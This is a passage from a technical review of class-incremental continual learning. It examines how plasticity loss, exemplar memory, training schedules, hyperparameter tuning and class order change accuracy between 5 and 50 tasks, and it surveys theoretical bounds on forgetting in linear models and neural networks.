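Old tasks also improved much more than tasks the network had not yet seen, which Inamdar and colleagues take as proof that the network was reacquiring earlier knowledge. This seems to conflict with the left-out-task experiment, but the advantage may come from the classifier rather than the features. An old task already has trained classifier weights, which ten gradient steps may be enough to realign, while a future task starts from untrained ones. The averages also include tasks the network had learned only recently.

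### Networks that keep all their data and still learn worse

Forgetting and misreading are both possible explanations only if the network once learned the class well. Dohare and colleagues tested that assumption in their experiment on loss of plasticity. They added CIFAR-100 classes five at a time over 20 rounds, and in each round continued training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on all images of all classes so far. For comparison, they also trained the same network from random weights on the same images in every round.

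The continually trained network was better than the retrained one at first, so its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

That gap can't be forgetting, because no class ever leaves the training data. It also can't come from classes never being trained against each other, because every pair appears together. In the last round both networks have the same 45,000 training images and the same test set. They differ only in their starting weights, which are random for one network and left by 19 earlier rounds for the other. Dohare and colleagues also found no correlation between when a class arrived and how accurately the network recognised it, whereas forgetting would have hurt the early classes most.

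Continual backpropagation, which reinitialises about one little-used unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates, eliminated the gap. That network reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes.

Methods with a small exemplar memory may also lose plasticity, but their results are harder to interpret. In Yan and colleagues' test, iCaRL, UCIR and PODNet scored about five points lower on new tasks than a fresh network did. These methods deliberately penalise change, so the shortfall may come from the penalty rather than from lost plasticity.

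A damaged classifier can also make later learning worse, and *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formal argument for this. The backbone learns from error signals that pass back through the classifier. Training on one task can concentrate the classifier's weights in the directions that task uses, which weakens the signals for a later task that needs other directions. The argument assumes that the weights can't grow freely and that the two tasks need sufficiently different directions. If the effect is large in practice, the classifier caused some of the poor feature quality that a probe measures.

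### From 5 tasks to 50

None of these studies measured the three sources at both 5 and 50 tasks on the same classes.

| Study | Number of tasks | Same classes cut into different numbers of tasks? | Possible answers at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 10 | No | One task's classes |
| Kim and Han | 5 and 10 half-first steps; 10 equal tasks | Yes | All 1,000 classes |
| Davari and colleagues | 10, 20 and 200 | No, the dataset changes too | One task's classes |
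| Anthes and colleagues | 10 | No | One task's classes |
| Hess and colleagues | 19 | No | One task's classes |
| Filus and colleagues | 2 and 10 | No, the longer run adds classes | One task's classes |
| Inamdar and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Yes, but the test changes from ten answers to five | One task's classes |
| Dohare and colleagues | 20 | No | All classes so far |

The existing measurements suggest that, for methods that preserve their early features, the part missing from the features probably grows with the number of tasks under equal splits, because the first task shrinks. AFC's 22-point shortfall with a first task of a tenth of the classes is some evidence for this. Under the half-first protocol the first task stays the same size, and Kim and Han's similar trends at 5 and 10 steps suggest that this part changes much less.

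The classifier's contribution to the fall is harder to predict. Its weights for the first classes have to stay accurate through 49 rounds of change in the backbone instead of 4, but methods that rebalance the classifier after each task already remove much of the error.

The effect of plasticity loss depends on what triggers it. In Dohare's experiment the loss appeared after eight rounds and 40 classes, and the design doesn't show whether the number of rounds or the number of classes was responsible. If the number of rounds matters, a 5-task run would end before the loss began, and a 50-task run would continue for 42 rounds after it. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found some evidence against a large effect. When they kept every old image, their smaller network was as accurate after 20 tasks as after 10. Dohare's schedule also gives each round 200 epochs regardless of its size, so 50 rounds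 would take 10,000 epochs and 5 rounds would take 1,000. Any difference between the two runs could therefore come from the amount of training as easily as from the number of tasks.

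## How memory, training schedule, tuning and class order change the slope

In Dohare's experiment, the amount of training grew with the number of rounds. Most comparisons between 5 tasks and 50 have a similar flaw. Researchers fix a few settings, such as 2,000 exemplars and 170 epochs per task, that have different effects in a short run and a long one. Memory, training schedule, hyperparameter tuning and class order can all make a method's curve steeper or flatter without any change to the method.

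### What 2,000 exemplars amount to in the last task

With 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, the last task of an equal split has this mix of images:

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Old images | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Old images as a share of the total | 17% | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| Images per new class | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
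| Images per old class | 25 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| Ratio per class, new to old | 20 | 22.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 |

The ratio of new to old images per class, which drives task-recency bias, barely changes, so the bias that builds up within each task should be about as strong in a 50-task run as in a 5-task run. Old images make up a larger share of the training data in the last task of the 50-task run, so a shortage of memory in that task can't explain why long runs score lower. If memory affects the slope, the likelier reason is that the learner goes through 49 updates on a small sample of the old classes instead of 4.

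### More memory flattens the curve

In *Forget Forgetting* (2025), Cho, Moon and colleagues varied both memory and the number of tasks. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, split into 10 or 20 equal tasks, with 20 or 200 exemplars per class (4% or 40% of the training images). The scores are accuracies after the last step, averaged over all tasks and five runs. Replay here means plain fine-tuning on the new images and the exemplars.

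| Method | 20 per class, 10 tasks | 20 per class, 20 tasks | Fall | 200 per class, 10 tasks | 200 per class, 20 tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 48.63 | 44.73 | 3.90 | 71.60 | 70.88 | 0.72 |
| iCaRL | 49.95 | 45.28 | 4.67 | 72.69 | 69.24 | 3.45 |
| BiC | 53.65 | 45.15 | 8.50 | 69.15 | 68.97 | 0.18 |
| WA | 61.32 | 52.36 | 8.96 | 71.42 | 70.35 | 1.07 |
| FOSTER | 66.22 | 55.94 | 10.28 | 73.53 | 71.80 | 1.73 |
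| DER | 63.95 | 55.42 | 8.53 | 74.64 | 70.91 | 3.73 |

Accuracy in this table falls by an average of 7.5 points with the small memory and 1.8 with the large one. The standard errors on the 10-task scores are about one point, so several of the falls at 200 exemplars can't be distinguished from zero.

The larger memory also removes most of the differences between methods. At 10 tasks, WA leads plain replay by 12.7 points with 20 exemplars per class and trails it slightly with 200. The way exemplars are chosen matters far less than how many are kept. When Cho and colleagues replaced random selection with reservoir sampling, no method's 10-task score moved by more than 0.7 points.

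Other results fit the same pattern. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues' network had a flat curve when it kept every old image, and AFC with Merge and Bound had a steep one when it kept one image per class. Belouadah and colleagues found that the number of tasks usually mattered more than the size of the memory, but they never let a method store more than 2% of the data.

So the steep slopes in the literature come partly from the convention of storing 4% of the data or less. The result doesn't separate the effect of forgetting from that of missing comparisons between classes, because more exemplars help with both.

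### Too much memory can slow new learning

A large memory can lower accuracy on new tasks, and in principle this effect grows with the number of tasks. In the last of 10 tasks, new images make up 74% of the training data with 20 exemplars per class and 22% with 200. In the last of 20 tasks, the shares are 57% and 12%. Cho and colleagues argue that as this share shrinks, the weights change less during each task and the network learns new classes less well. In their 10-task runs, accuracy on new tasks fell as memory grew.

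Their derivation is weaker than the measurement. Their upper limit on the size of an update simplifies to an expression that doesn't contain the share of new images, so it can't shrink with that share. The intuition still holds if the network already fits its old images, because those images then produce almost no error signal and dilute the signal from the new ones.

To see whether continued training was holding the network back, Cho and colleagues compared it with a network that started from random weights at every task and trained on the same new images and exemplars. These are 10-task scores on CIFAR-100:

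| Exemplars per class | 20 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the previous network | 48.63 | 66.11 | 71.60 | 73.29 | 75.71 |
| Start again from random weights | 46.15 | 64.73 | 69.96 | 76.02 | 78.94 |

With up to 200 exemplars per class, the old network is the better starting point, presumably because its weights retain information about images that the stored exemplars don't. From 300 upwards, training from scratch is about three points more accurate. Loss of plasticity of the kind Dohare and colleagues found therefore shows up as a net loss of accuracy only when the learner has most of its old data. At the usual 20 exemplars, it is either hidden by much larger losses or absent.

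Cho and colleagues' remedy pulls the less important weights halfway back to their previous values partway through each task, then averages the weights over the rest of training. With 20 exemplars per class, it loses 2.39 points between 10 and 20 tasks, the smallest fall of any method they tested. Its result with 200 exemplars is unclear because the paper reports a gain of 0.22 points from 10 tasks to 20, but the scores it prints, 74.49 and 76.65, differ by 2.16.

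### Counting stored networks as memory

DER keeps a whole network for every task, and a limit of 2,000 exemplars doesn't count the memory those networks take. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts both networks and exemplars. A ResNet-32 has 463,504 four-byte parameters and a CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so one network takes as much memory as 603 images. The paper gives every method the memory that DER has used by the end of the run, and methods with a single network use the difference to store more exemplars. In a 10-task run, they store 7,431 exemplars instead of 2,000.

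They also introduced MEMO, which shares the shallow layers among all tasks, adds a copy of only the deepest layers for each task and spends the saving on exemplars. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 with memory matched in this way:

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 55.61 | 58.78 | +3.17 |
| iCaRL | 58.52 | 59.24 | +0.72 |
| WA | 59.26 | 61.00 | +1.74 |
| DER | 60.26 | 57.34 | −2.92 |
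| MEMO | 61.98 | 62.59 | +0.61 |

Four of the five methods score higher with 20 tasks than with 10 because the memory budget is matched to DER's, which grows with every task. The matched budget is about 13,450 exemplars at 20 tasks. At the same conversion rate from memory to exemplars, it would reach about 31,500 at 50 tasks, or 63% of the training set. The scores come from a single standard class order, so I would not read much into changes of under a point, but the slope has clearly reversed for replay.

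The effect is more extreme with the network used in the DER paper. A ResNet-18 uses as much memory as about 14,550 CIFAR images, so from the fifth task on, an unpruned DER built from these networks uses enough memory to store all of CIFAR-100. Its curve is flat from 5 tasks to 50 when the number of exemplars is held constant, but the comparison would look quite different if total memory were held constant instead.

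If total memory stayed fixed as tasks were added, DER's networks would shrink instead. When Zhou and colleagues limited memory to the space of one ResNet-32 and 2,000 exemplars, each of DER's ten networks had only two convolutional layers, and DER fell behind the methods that used a single ResNet-32. With 50 tasks, the same space would allow about 9,300 parameters per network.

### Training grows with the number of tasks

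A fixed number of epochs per task makes a longer run replay each exemplar more often, as with PODNet's schedule, and it also raises the total amount of training. With the 170 epochs per task that Zhou and colleagues use and a fixed total of 2,000 exemplars, the whole run on CIFAR-100 adds up as follows:

| Number of tasks | Images processed over the run | Share that are replays | Epochs per task that would match the 5-task total |
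|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9 million | 14% | 170 |
| 10 | 11.6 million | 26% | 145 |
| 20 | 15.0 million | 43% | 112 |
| 50 | 25.2 million | 66% | 67 |

The 50-task run does two and a half times as much training as the 5-task run, and two-thirds of that training is on old images. A paper that reports a fall in accuracy between the two runs is therefore comparing different amounts of training as well as different numbers of tasks.

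This also complicates the memory results. In the setup of Cho and colleagues, going from 10 tasks to 20 increases total training by 17% with 20 exemplars per class and by 71% with 200. The runs whose accuracy held up best at 20 tasks also got the most extra training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the larger memory.

Cho and colleagues think computation is a more realistic limit than memory. They give prices of over $30 an hour for a cloud machine with eight A100 processors and under $25 a month for a terabyte of storage. At that storage price, keeping the whole CIFAR-100 training set costs less than half a cent a month. They cite three studies from 2023 that limit computation, and note that those studies did not vary memory over its full range. In their own runs and in those of Zhou and colleagues, total training rises with the number of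 tasks, so neither set of results shows what the slope would be under a fixed training budget.

Cutting a 50-task run to 67 epochs per task could help or hurt. The network would have less time to drift and fewer chances to memorise the same exemplars, but it would also learn each new class less thoroughly. Cha and Cho's search for good settings gives some indirect evidence. They trained the first task for 200 epochs and let the search choose from 30 to 200 epochs for each later task. For PODNet, the search picked 30 epochs in four of the five scenarios listed and 70 in the other, compared with 160 in the standard code. For iCaRL, it picked 200 in every ImageNet scenario. The search also changed the learning rate, batch size and other settings, so epochs alone may not be responsible. Still, a single schedule probably suits some methods much better than others, and methods that work best with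 short training on later tasks could lose the most accuracy as the number of tasks grows.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho replaced the usual practice of tuning and testing on the same sequence with this procedure:

1. Draw 30 random combinations of a method's settings.
2. Train with each combination on five class orders of one dataset, and keep the one with the best harmonic mean of final and average incremental accuracy.
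3. Use that combination unchanged on five class orders of a different set of classes, with the same number and size of tasks.

That procedure takes 155 full runs for one method in one scenario, and the study included more than 8,000 experiments. Even before the switch of dataset, tuning raised final accuracy well above what the standard settings gave. With ten equal tasks on 100 ImageNet classes, BiC rose from 39.61% to 54.22% and PODNet from 46.66% to 55.35%.

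Two recent methods, FOSTER and MEMO, ranked lower on new classes than on the classes used for tuning. On the tuning classes, they came second and third behind DER, with average accuracies of 71.99 and 71.25 against 69.54 for WA. On 100 other ImageNet classes, they scored 68.41 and 71.35, behind WA (72.93), BiC (71.81) and PODNet (71.76), and only DER stayed clearly ahead. BEEF, another recent method that expands its network, failed to train for some seeds because its loss became undefined.

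Cha and Cho conclude that the field has overestimated its newest methods. For FOSTER and MEMO, that conclusion depends on which score is used. By final accuracy on the same new classes, MEMO (61.94) and FOSTER (61.46) still beat WA (59.89), BiC (58.77) and PODNet (57.48). Final accuracy is the better score for comparing numbers of tasks, so their loss of rank matters less here than it seems to.

To isolate the effect of tuning, Cha and Cho tested on the same 50 CIFAR-100 classes twice, once with settings tuned on the other 50 classes and once with settings tuned on 50 ImageNet classes. When the first task had 25 classes and the next five tasks had five each, BiC's final accuracy was 58.22% with the CIFAR settings and 39.65% with the ImageNet settings, while MEMO's was 64.64% and 50.58%. With ten equal tasks, switching settings changed each method's final accuracy by less than two points.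 Whether BiC does better with six tasks or with ten therefore depends on the tuning images.

### Tuning changes the slope for pretrained models

Cha and Cho ran the tests on pretrained models with 10 and with 20 equal tasks, tuning separately for each, so the results bear directly on the slope. The table gives final accuracy on ImageNet-A. The two halves of the table use the same methods and test, and differ only in the dataset used for tuning. The paper calls APER "Adam".

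| Method | Tuned on CUB-200: 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Change | Tuned on ImageNet-R: 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 45.13 | 40.92 | −4.21 | 43.50 | 36.97 | −6.53 |
| DualPrompt | 39.97 | 44.00 | +4.03 | 39.47 | 47.54 | +8.07 |
| CODA-Prompt | 51.63 | 48.20 | −3.43 | 52.39 | 50.07 | −2.32 |
| APER | 57.03 | 49.61 | −7.42 | 56.63 | 53.86 | −2.77 |
| EASE | 49.32 | 49.37 | +0.05 | 54.76 | 53.99 | −0.77 |
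| RanPAC | 66.14 | 62.95 | −3.19 | 63.78 | 38.53 | −25.25 |

APER's accuracy falls nearly three times as much with one set of tuning data as with the other. RanPAC's falls by 3 points or 25, depending on the set. The 25-point fall has a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs, so some of those runs must have collapsed. RanPAC fits its classifier with a closed-form solution, which ought to make it one of the steadiest methods as tasks are added, but bad settings evidently can prevent that.

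DualPrompt scores higher with more tasks under both, probably because the search found poor settings for it at 10 tasks. The search tries 30 of the millions of possible combinations of settings.

A method's accuracy can stay flat as the number of tasks grows and still be low. Tuned on CUB-200, EASE scores 61.96 on ImageNet-R at 10 tasks and 61.94 at 20. L2P, a much older method, falls more but scores higher at the same task counts, with 71.86 and 69.93. EASE itself reaches 76.17 at 10 tasks in the results of Fu and colleagues.

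None of these runs tuned settings at 10 tasks and then used them at 50, and Cha and Cho list unpredictable task numbers as a limitation of their protocol. The closest evidence comes from CLARE. At 100 tasks, the setting that worked best for CLARE at 10 tasks did much worse than the default. Cho and colleagues used the same training settings in every experiment, so the falls they report between 10 and 20 tasks include any loss from settings that don't suit the number of tasks.

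### Ninety class orders

Lai and colleagues measured the effect of class order by running all 90 orders in which six classes can arrive in three tasks of two. For one prompt-based method on CIFAR-100 classes, the easiest order scored up to 20 points higher than the hardest. Scores across the 90 orders roughly followed a normal curve.

A range of 20 points among 90 normally distributed scores implies a standard deviation of about 4. The mean of the usual three random class orders has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If a paper drew three orders at 5 tasks and three different ones at 50, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 3.3 points, as large as the whole fall reported for DER. Papers that reuse the same seeds at every number of tasks avoid part of this noise, because they split the same class orders at different points.

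Six classes is an extreme case, though, and chance has less effect with 100 or 200. In Cha and Cho's results, standard deviations over five class orders are mostly below 3 points.

Lai and colleagues also found that three random orders underestimate the spread, partly because the formula they give for the usual practice divides by three instead of two. With three normally distributed scores, that formula gives on average 72% of the true standard deviation. Their claim that the usual practice tends to overestimate the mean can be true of a particular draw but not of random sampling in general, because the mean of a random sample is unbiased.

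Their estimate of how many orders a reliable mean needs is also too high. For 100 classes they ask for about 20,000 random orders to get within ten points with 95% confidence, because their formula grows with the number of possible orders. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 185 orders, however many are possible. With a standard deviation of 4 points, about 60 orders would put the mean within one point.

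### Choosing easy and hard orders on purpose

Random orders are a poor way to find the worst case, and this is the better argument for the alternative that Lai and colleagues propose, called EDGE. It works as follows:

1. Encode the name of every class with the text half of CLIP, and compute how similar each pair of names is.
2. Build an easy order, in which neighbouring tasks are as similar as possible, and a hard order, in which they are as different as possible.
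3. Add one random order, and report the mean and standard deviation of the three scores.

In the six-class test, most methods scored higher when neighbouring tasks were more similar, and EDGE came closer to the true distribution of scores than three random orders did. It takes no more compute than the usual practice, but its standard deviation can overstate the spread. If the easy and hard orders were the best and worst of the 90, and scored ten points above and below the middle, the three scores would have a standard deviation of about 8, twice the true value. The gap between the easy and hard scores is therefore more useful to report.

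EDGE ranks class orders at a fixed number of tasks, and its similarity scores can't be compared across different numbers of tasks. The score adds up the similarities between every class in a task and every class in the next. After scaling, it equals the average similarity times the number of classes per task, so the same average similarity gives a score ten times larger with 5 tasks than with 50.

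The theory behind it predicts that accuracy will vary more between class orders when there are more tasks. An equal split of 100 classes has 1,600 pairs of classes in neighbouring tasks at T = 5 and 196 at T = 50, and an average over fewer pairs varies more from one random order to the next. The evidence for this prediction is thin. In Cha and Cho's ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A results, with settings tuned on CUB-200, the standard deviation over class orders was higher at 20 tasks than at 10 in seven of twelve comparisons, lower in four and equal in one.

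### Tasks of uneven size

Equal tasks are a convenience, and a real stream would rarely deliver its classes in equal groups. The number of tasks says less about an uneven split, because the same T can leave very different numbers of class pairs sharing a task. With 100 classes and task sizes n(1) to n(T), that number is

[n(1)² + n(2)² + … + n(T)² − 100] / 2

Splitting 100 classes into 50 tasks of two gives 50 pairs of classes that share a task. Twenty-five tasks of one class and 25 of three give 75 pairs, and one task of 51 classes followed by 49 single-class tasks gives 1,275. Equal task sizes always give the fewest pairs for a given number of tasks, so if missing comparisons between classes in different tasks cause much of the decline, an equal split is the hardest 50-task split to learn.

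Random task sizes would also make the size of the first task vary between runs. This would increase the spread in results for a learner that freezes its features after that task, such as FeCAM.

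## What law forgetting follows as tasks are added

Almost every curve so far stops at 50 tasks, but a system in continuous use could encounter hundreds. How its accuracy would fall beyond 50 depends on the shape of the curve. Over a short range, it can be hard to tell whether the loss is fixed per task, fixed per doubling of the number of tasks, or levelling off.

### Growth per doubling from 5 to 50 tasks

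The equal-split comparison in the DER paper is useful for seeing how forgetting grows with the number of tasks, because every method in it has the same data, network and exemplar memory. The table gives each method's gap to the joint-training bound in average incremental accuracy, and the growth of that gap per doubling of the number of tasks. Going from 20 tasks to 50 is 1.32 doublings, so the last column is the increase in the gap over that range divided by 1.32.

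| Method | Gap, 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | Per doubling, 5 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 20 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 9.3 | 15.1 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| BiC | 7.3 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 19.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| WA | 7.6 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| DER without pruning | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| UCIR | 17.6 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
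| PODNet | 13.7 | 22.4 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

A fixed loss per doubling of the number of tasks, which is a logarithmic law, fits iCaRL, WA and DER much better than a fixed loss per task. Least-squares fits of the logarithmic law give losses of 4.9, 3.0 and 1.8 points per doubling, respectively, and pass within 0.7 points of all twelve values. Straight lines in the number of tasks miss by up to 3.1 points. iCaRL's gap widens by 1.18 points for each extra task between 5 and 10 tasks, but by only 0.18 between 20 and 50.

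For UCIR and PODNet, the gap grows less with each doubling of the number of tasks, T. The formula 25.7 − 41/T comes within 0.4 points of all four UCIR gaps. For PODNet, 32.5 − 100/T is almost exact from 10 tasks up but 1.2 points too low at 5. Both curves approach a ceiling, as expected if missing comparisons between classes caused the loss, because the share of class pairs that appear together in a task shrinks roughly as 1/T. However, each formula has two parameters fitted to only four points, so the fits are weak evidence for any mechanism.

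A harder test is to predict the 50-task results from those with fewer tasks. If each method's gap kept growing by the same amount per doubling as it did between 5 and 20 tasks, the gap at 50 would be larger than measured for all six methods, by 0.5 points for BiC, 1.9 for iCaRL and 6.1 for PODNet. The logarithmic law therefore overstates the decline even when extended only from 20 tasks to 50. Assuming constant growth per added task instead overestimates iCaRL's gap by 17 points.

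These fits rest on one dataset and three class orders, and they use averages, which include many easy early tests. iCaRL's final accuracy falls by 9.0, 7.0 and 5.4 points per doubling over the same three intervals (the 5-task score comes from a different paper), so its decline slows more than the average's does. Nobody has proposed a mechanism that would produce a logarithm, and several causes that each follow a different curve could add up to one that looks logarithmic between 5 and 50 tasks.

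### A linear model in which forgetting shrinks

Theorists have derived the exact law of forgetting for a much simpler learner. That learner forgets less as tasks are added, whereas forgetting on the benchmarks increases.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each task is a regression problem with a data matrix X and a list of correct answers y. The model has more weights than any one task can pin down, so infinitely many settings fit each task perfectly. The learner starts from its current weights and runs gradient descent to convergence on the new task alone, which takes it to the nearest weights that fit that task:

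w(t) = w(t−1) + X⁺(y − X w(t−1))

X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which turns the remaining errors into the smallest change of weights that removes them. Forgetting after k tasks is the mean squared error of the final weights on everything fitted so far:

F(k) = [‖X(1)w(k) − y(1)‖² + … + ‖X(k)w(k) − y(k)‖²] / k

The learner has zero error on each task just after fitting it, so any later error is forgetting. The theory also assumes that a single set of weights, w*, fits all the tasks.

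With only two weights, the process can be drawn on paper. If each task is a single equation, its perfect solutions form a line, and all the lines cross at w*. Fitting a task means moving to the nearest point on its line. Suppose the learner alternates between two tasks whose lines meet at an angle θ, and that its distance from w* is 1 after the first fit. Each further fit multiplies the distance by cos θ. After k fits, the squared error on the other task is

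(cos θ)^(2(k−1)) × (sin θ)²

| Angle between the two lines | After 2 fits | After 10 fits | After 50 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| The worst angle for that number of fits | 0.25 (45°) | 0.039 (18°) | 0.007 (8°) |

When the learner has seen each task once, forgetting is greatest for pairs of tasks at a middling angle. After many repeats, it is greatest for nearly aligned tasks, because each fit barely moves the weights towards w*. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues found the same pattern for tasks of any size. In the bottom row, the error is close to 0.37/k, so even for the worst pair of tasks, forgetting shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of fits.

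Forgetting depends heavily on the order of the tasks. Suppose there are 50 tasks and each one's line is turned 1.8 degrees from the one before, so that the last is almost at right angles to the first. The learner follows the turning line and hardly approaches w*. It ends with an average squared error of 0.47 on the tasks it has seen, or 0.50 if 500 tasks are spread over the same quarter turn. Shuffling the same tasks reduces the error almost to zero. The unshuffled sequence would count as easy under Lai and colleagues' similarity score, because its neighbouring tasks are almost identical. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic when its worst case does not shrink to zero as the number of fits grows. They show that without restrictions on the order, some sequences make forgetting as large as it can possibly be.

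### The rate under random order

A random order rules this out. By Pythagoras, each fit reduces the squared distance to w* by the square of the distance the weights just moved. For suitably scaled inputs, that reduction is the error on that task before the fit. The reductions can't add up to more than the squared starting distance, ‖w*‖², so over k random tasks the average error on the next task is at most ‖w*‖²/k. Proving that the final weights are about as good as the weights along the way are on average is harder, and theorists took four years to get the rate right.

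The 2022 paper bounded forgetting under random order by d/k, where d is the number of weights. For a ResNet-32, which has 464,000 weights, such a bound would be uninformative until there were hundreds of thousands of tasks. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed the dependence on d. They proved that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss, and obtained a rate of k to the power −1/4. They also proved a rate of T to the power −1/4 for T tasks in random order with no repeats, so forgetting in the linear model falls without repetition, provided the order is random.

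Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, proved that when tasks are drawn at random, no learner can guarantee an expected loss that falls faster than 1/k, where k is the number of tasks seen, because it has no information about the tasks it hasn't seen. They also showed that adding a penalty on changes to the weights gives a rate of (log k)/k if the penalty's strength is constant and 1/k if it grows during the run. The best constant strength is proportional to ln k − 1, which is 0.6 for 5 tasks, 2.9 for 50 and 5.2 for 500, so even in linear regression a penalty tuned for a short run is too weak for a long one.

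It remained unclear whether the plain learner, without a penalty, could do as well. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) raised the exponent in its rate from 1/4 to 3/4. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, then reached 1/k with a proof that ChatGPT found after Gemini had supplied the key connection. The proof compares a run of k + 1 random tasks with the shorter runs made by deleting one task. Because the tasks are drawn independently, each shorter run behaves statistically like an ordinary run of k tasks. The combined effect of all k + 1 deletions stays below a fixed limit, so the average effect of one deletion is at most that limit divided by k + 1.

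*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, October 2026) gives a simpler argument and an explicit upper bound on forgetting of 10‖w*‖²/k for inputs of bounded size. For classification tasks that one linear model can separate, the bound is 129‖w*‖² × log²(ek)/k, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

The learner never gets further from w* than its starting point, so forgetting on the scale these bounds use can't exceed ‖w*‖²/2. Because of their constants, the regression bound improves on this limit only after 20 tasks, and the classification bound only after about 34,000. The theory therefore establishes the long-run trend but doesn't determine most of the curve between 5 and 50 tasks.

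### Why benchmark accuracy goes the other way

In the theory, k is the length of a stream that keeps adding information about the same unknown w*. A split benchmark has a fixed set of images, and T is the number of tasks they are divided into, so splitting CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks instead of 5 adds no information about any class.

The linear results also require that a single solution fit every task. A large network can probably meet this condition on the training images, since it can fit all 50,000 at once. But these theorems define forgetting as error on data the learner has trained on, while benchmarks measure accuracy on new images, where even joint training reaches only about 80%.

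A bigger difference is that the theory's tasks come from a common pool. Each new task is another constraint on the same weights, and fitting it tends to restore performance on earlier tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, and also Levinstein and colleagues, treat random orders as a model of split benchmarks because a seed shuffles the classes. That is fair for the order of the tasks but less so for their content, because a task with two new classes contains no images of any old class. Training on it pushes the network to lower the old classes' scores on every image it sees.

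No new classes arrive in the linear model either. It outputs a number, and its range of possible answers is the same after 500 tasks as after one. A class-incremental learner has to choose among more tasks as T grows, which accounted for HAT's whole decline between 10 and 20 tasks. Squared error can also hide poor accuracy. If the target is 1 for the right class and 0 for the other 99, a network that outputs 0 for everything has a mean squared error of only 0.01 per output, but its accuracy is no better than guessing.

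In Lesort and colleagues' 2022 experiments, classes return and plain training gains accuracy, which suggests that drawing tasks from a common pool of classes matters in ordinary networks too. If each task draws two of 100 classes, the learner will have seen about 64% of the classes after 50 tasks. By 500 tasks it has almost certainly seen every class, on average ten times each. The benefit of repetition therefore comes mostly after the usual benchmark stops. Accuracy can rise in that setting and fall on a split benchmark without contradiction, and neither result can substitute for the other.

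### What happens to the guarantee in a network

Replacing the linear model with a network removes the guarantee, even when one solution fits every task. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) study networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of it, as in a ReLU network without bias terms. They prove that, with a very weak penalty on weight changes, learning a task moves the network to the nearest weights that classify the task's images with a safe margin, up to an overall scale.

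The geometry is the same as for the lines in the plane, except that the sets of good weights are now curved. In a linear model, moving to the nearest point of a task's set always brings the learner closer to every shared solution. With curved sets, that move can take it further away. Schliserman and colleagues found catastrophic forgetting in a model with only four parameters trained on two tasks. They also proved that a network converges if it starts close enough to a shared solution and trains on the tasks repeatedly, in a cycle or at random. That result does not apply to a split benchmark, where the network trains on each task once and starts from random or pretrained weights.

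Other theorists derive limits on forgetting that contain the number of tasks explicitly. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, analysed a network with one hidden layer on artificial two-class problems whose cluster centres are at right angles from task to task. Leaving out logarithms and one smaller term, the rise in the first task's training loss after T tasks is at most of the order of

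ηs√(T − 1) / (d√n) + η²s²T² / √m

where η is the learning rate, s the number of training steps per task, n the number of images per task, d the input size and m the number of hidden units. In a very wide network, the second term disappears and the limit grows with the square root of the number of later tasks.

The predicted effect of splitting a dataset into more tasks depends on the training schedule. Splitting CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks instead of 5 raises √(T − 1) from 2 to 7 and reduces n from 10,000 to 1,000. With the same number of steps per task, the first term grows elevenfold and the second a hundredfold. With the same number of epochs, each small task gets a tenth of the steps, so the first term grows by only 11% and the second does not change. This matches the earlier argument that small tasks may do proportionally less harm.

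But the theorem doesn't cover either case well. It requires enough steps to learn each task fully, and a number of images per task that grows in proportion to T, whereas splitting a fixed dataset into more tasks leaves fewer images for each. In experiments mostly using two to six tasks, Taheri and colleagues found that giving the later tasks more data reduced forgetting of the first, on the artificial problems and on small digit and clothing datasets.

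Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, avoid assumptions about the network and instead limit how steep the loss is and how quickly its slope can change. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), their limit on forgetting has three parts. One depends on how well the gradients of old and new tasks agree, one on the number of training images, and one on the learning rate and the number of tasks. With T tasks of N steps each, the part with the number of tasks is proportional to:

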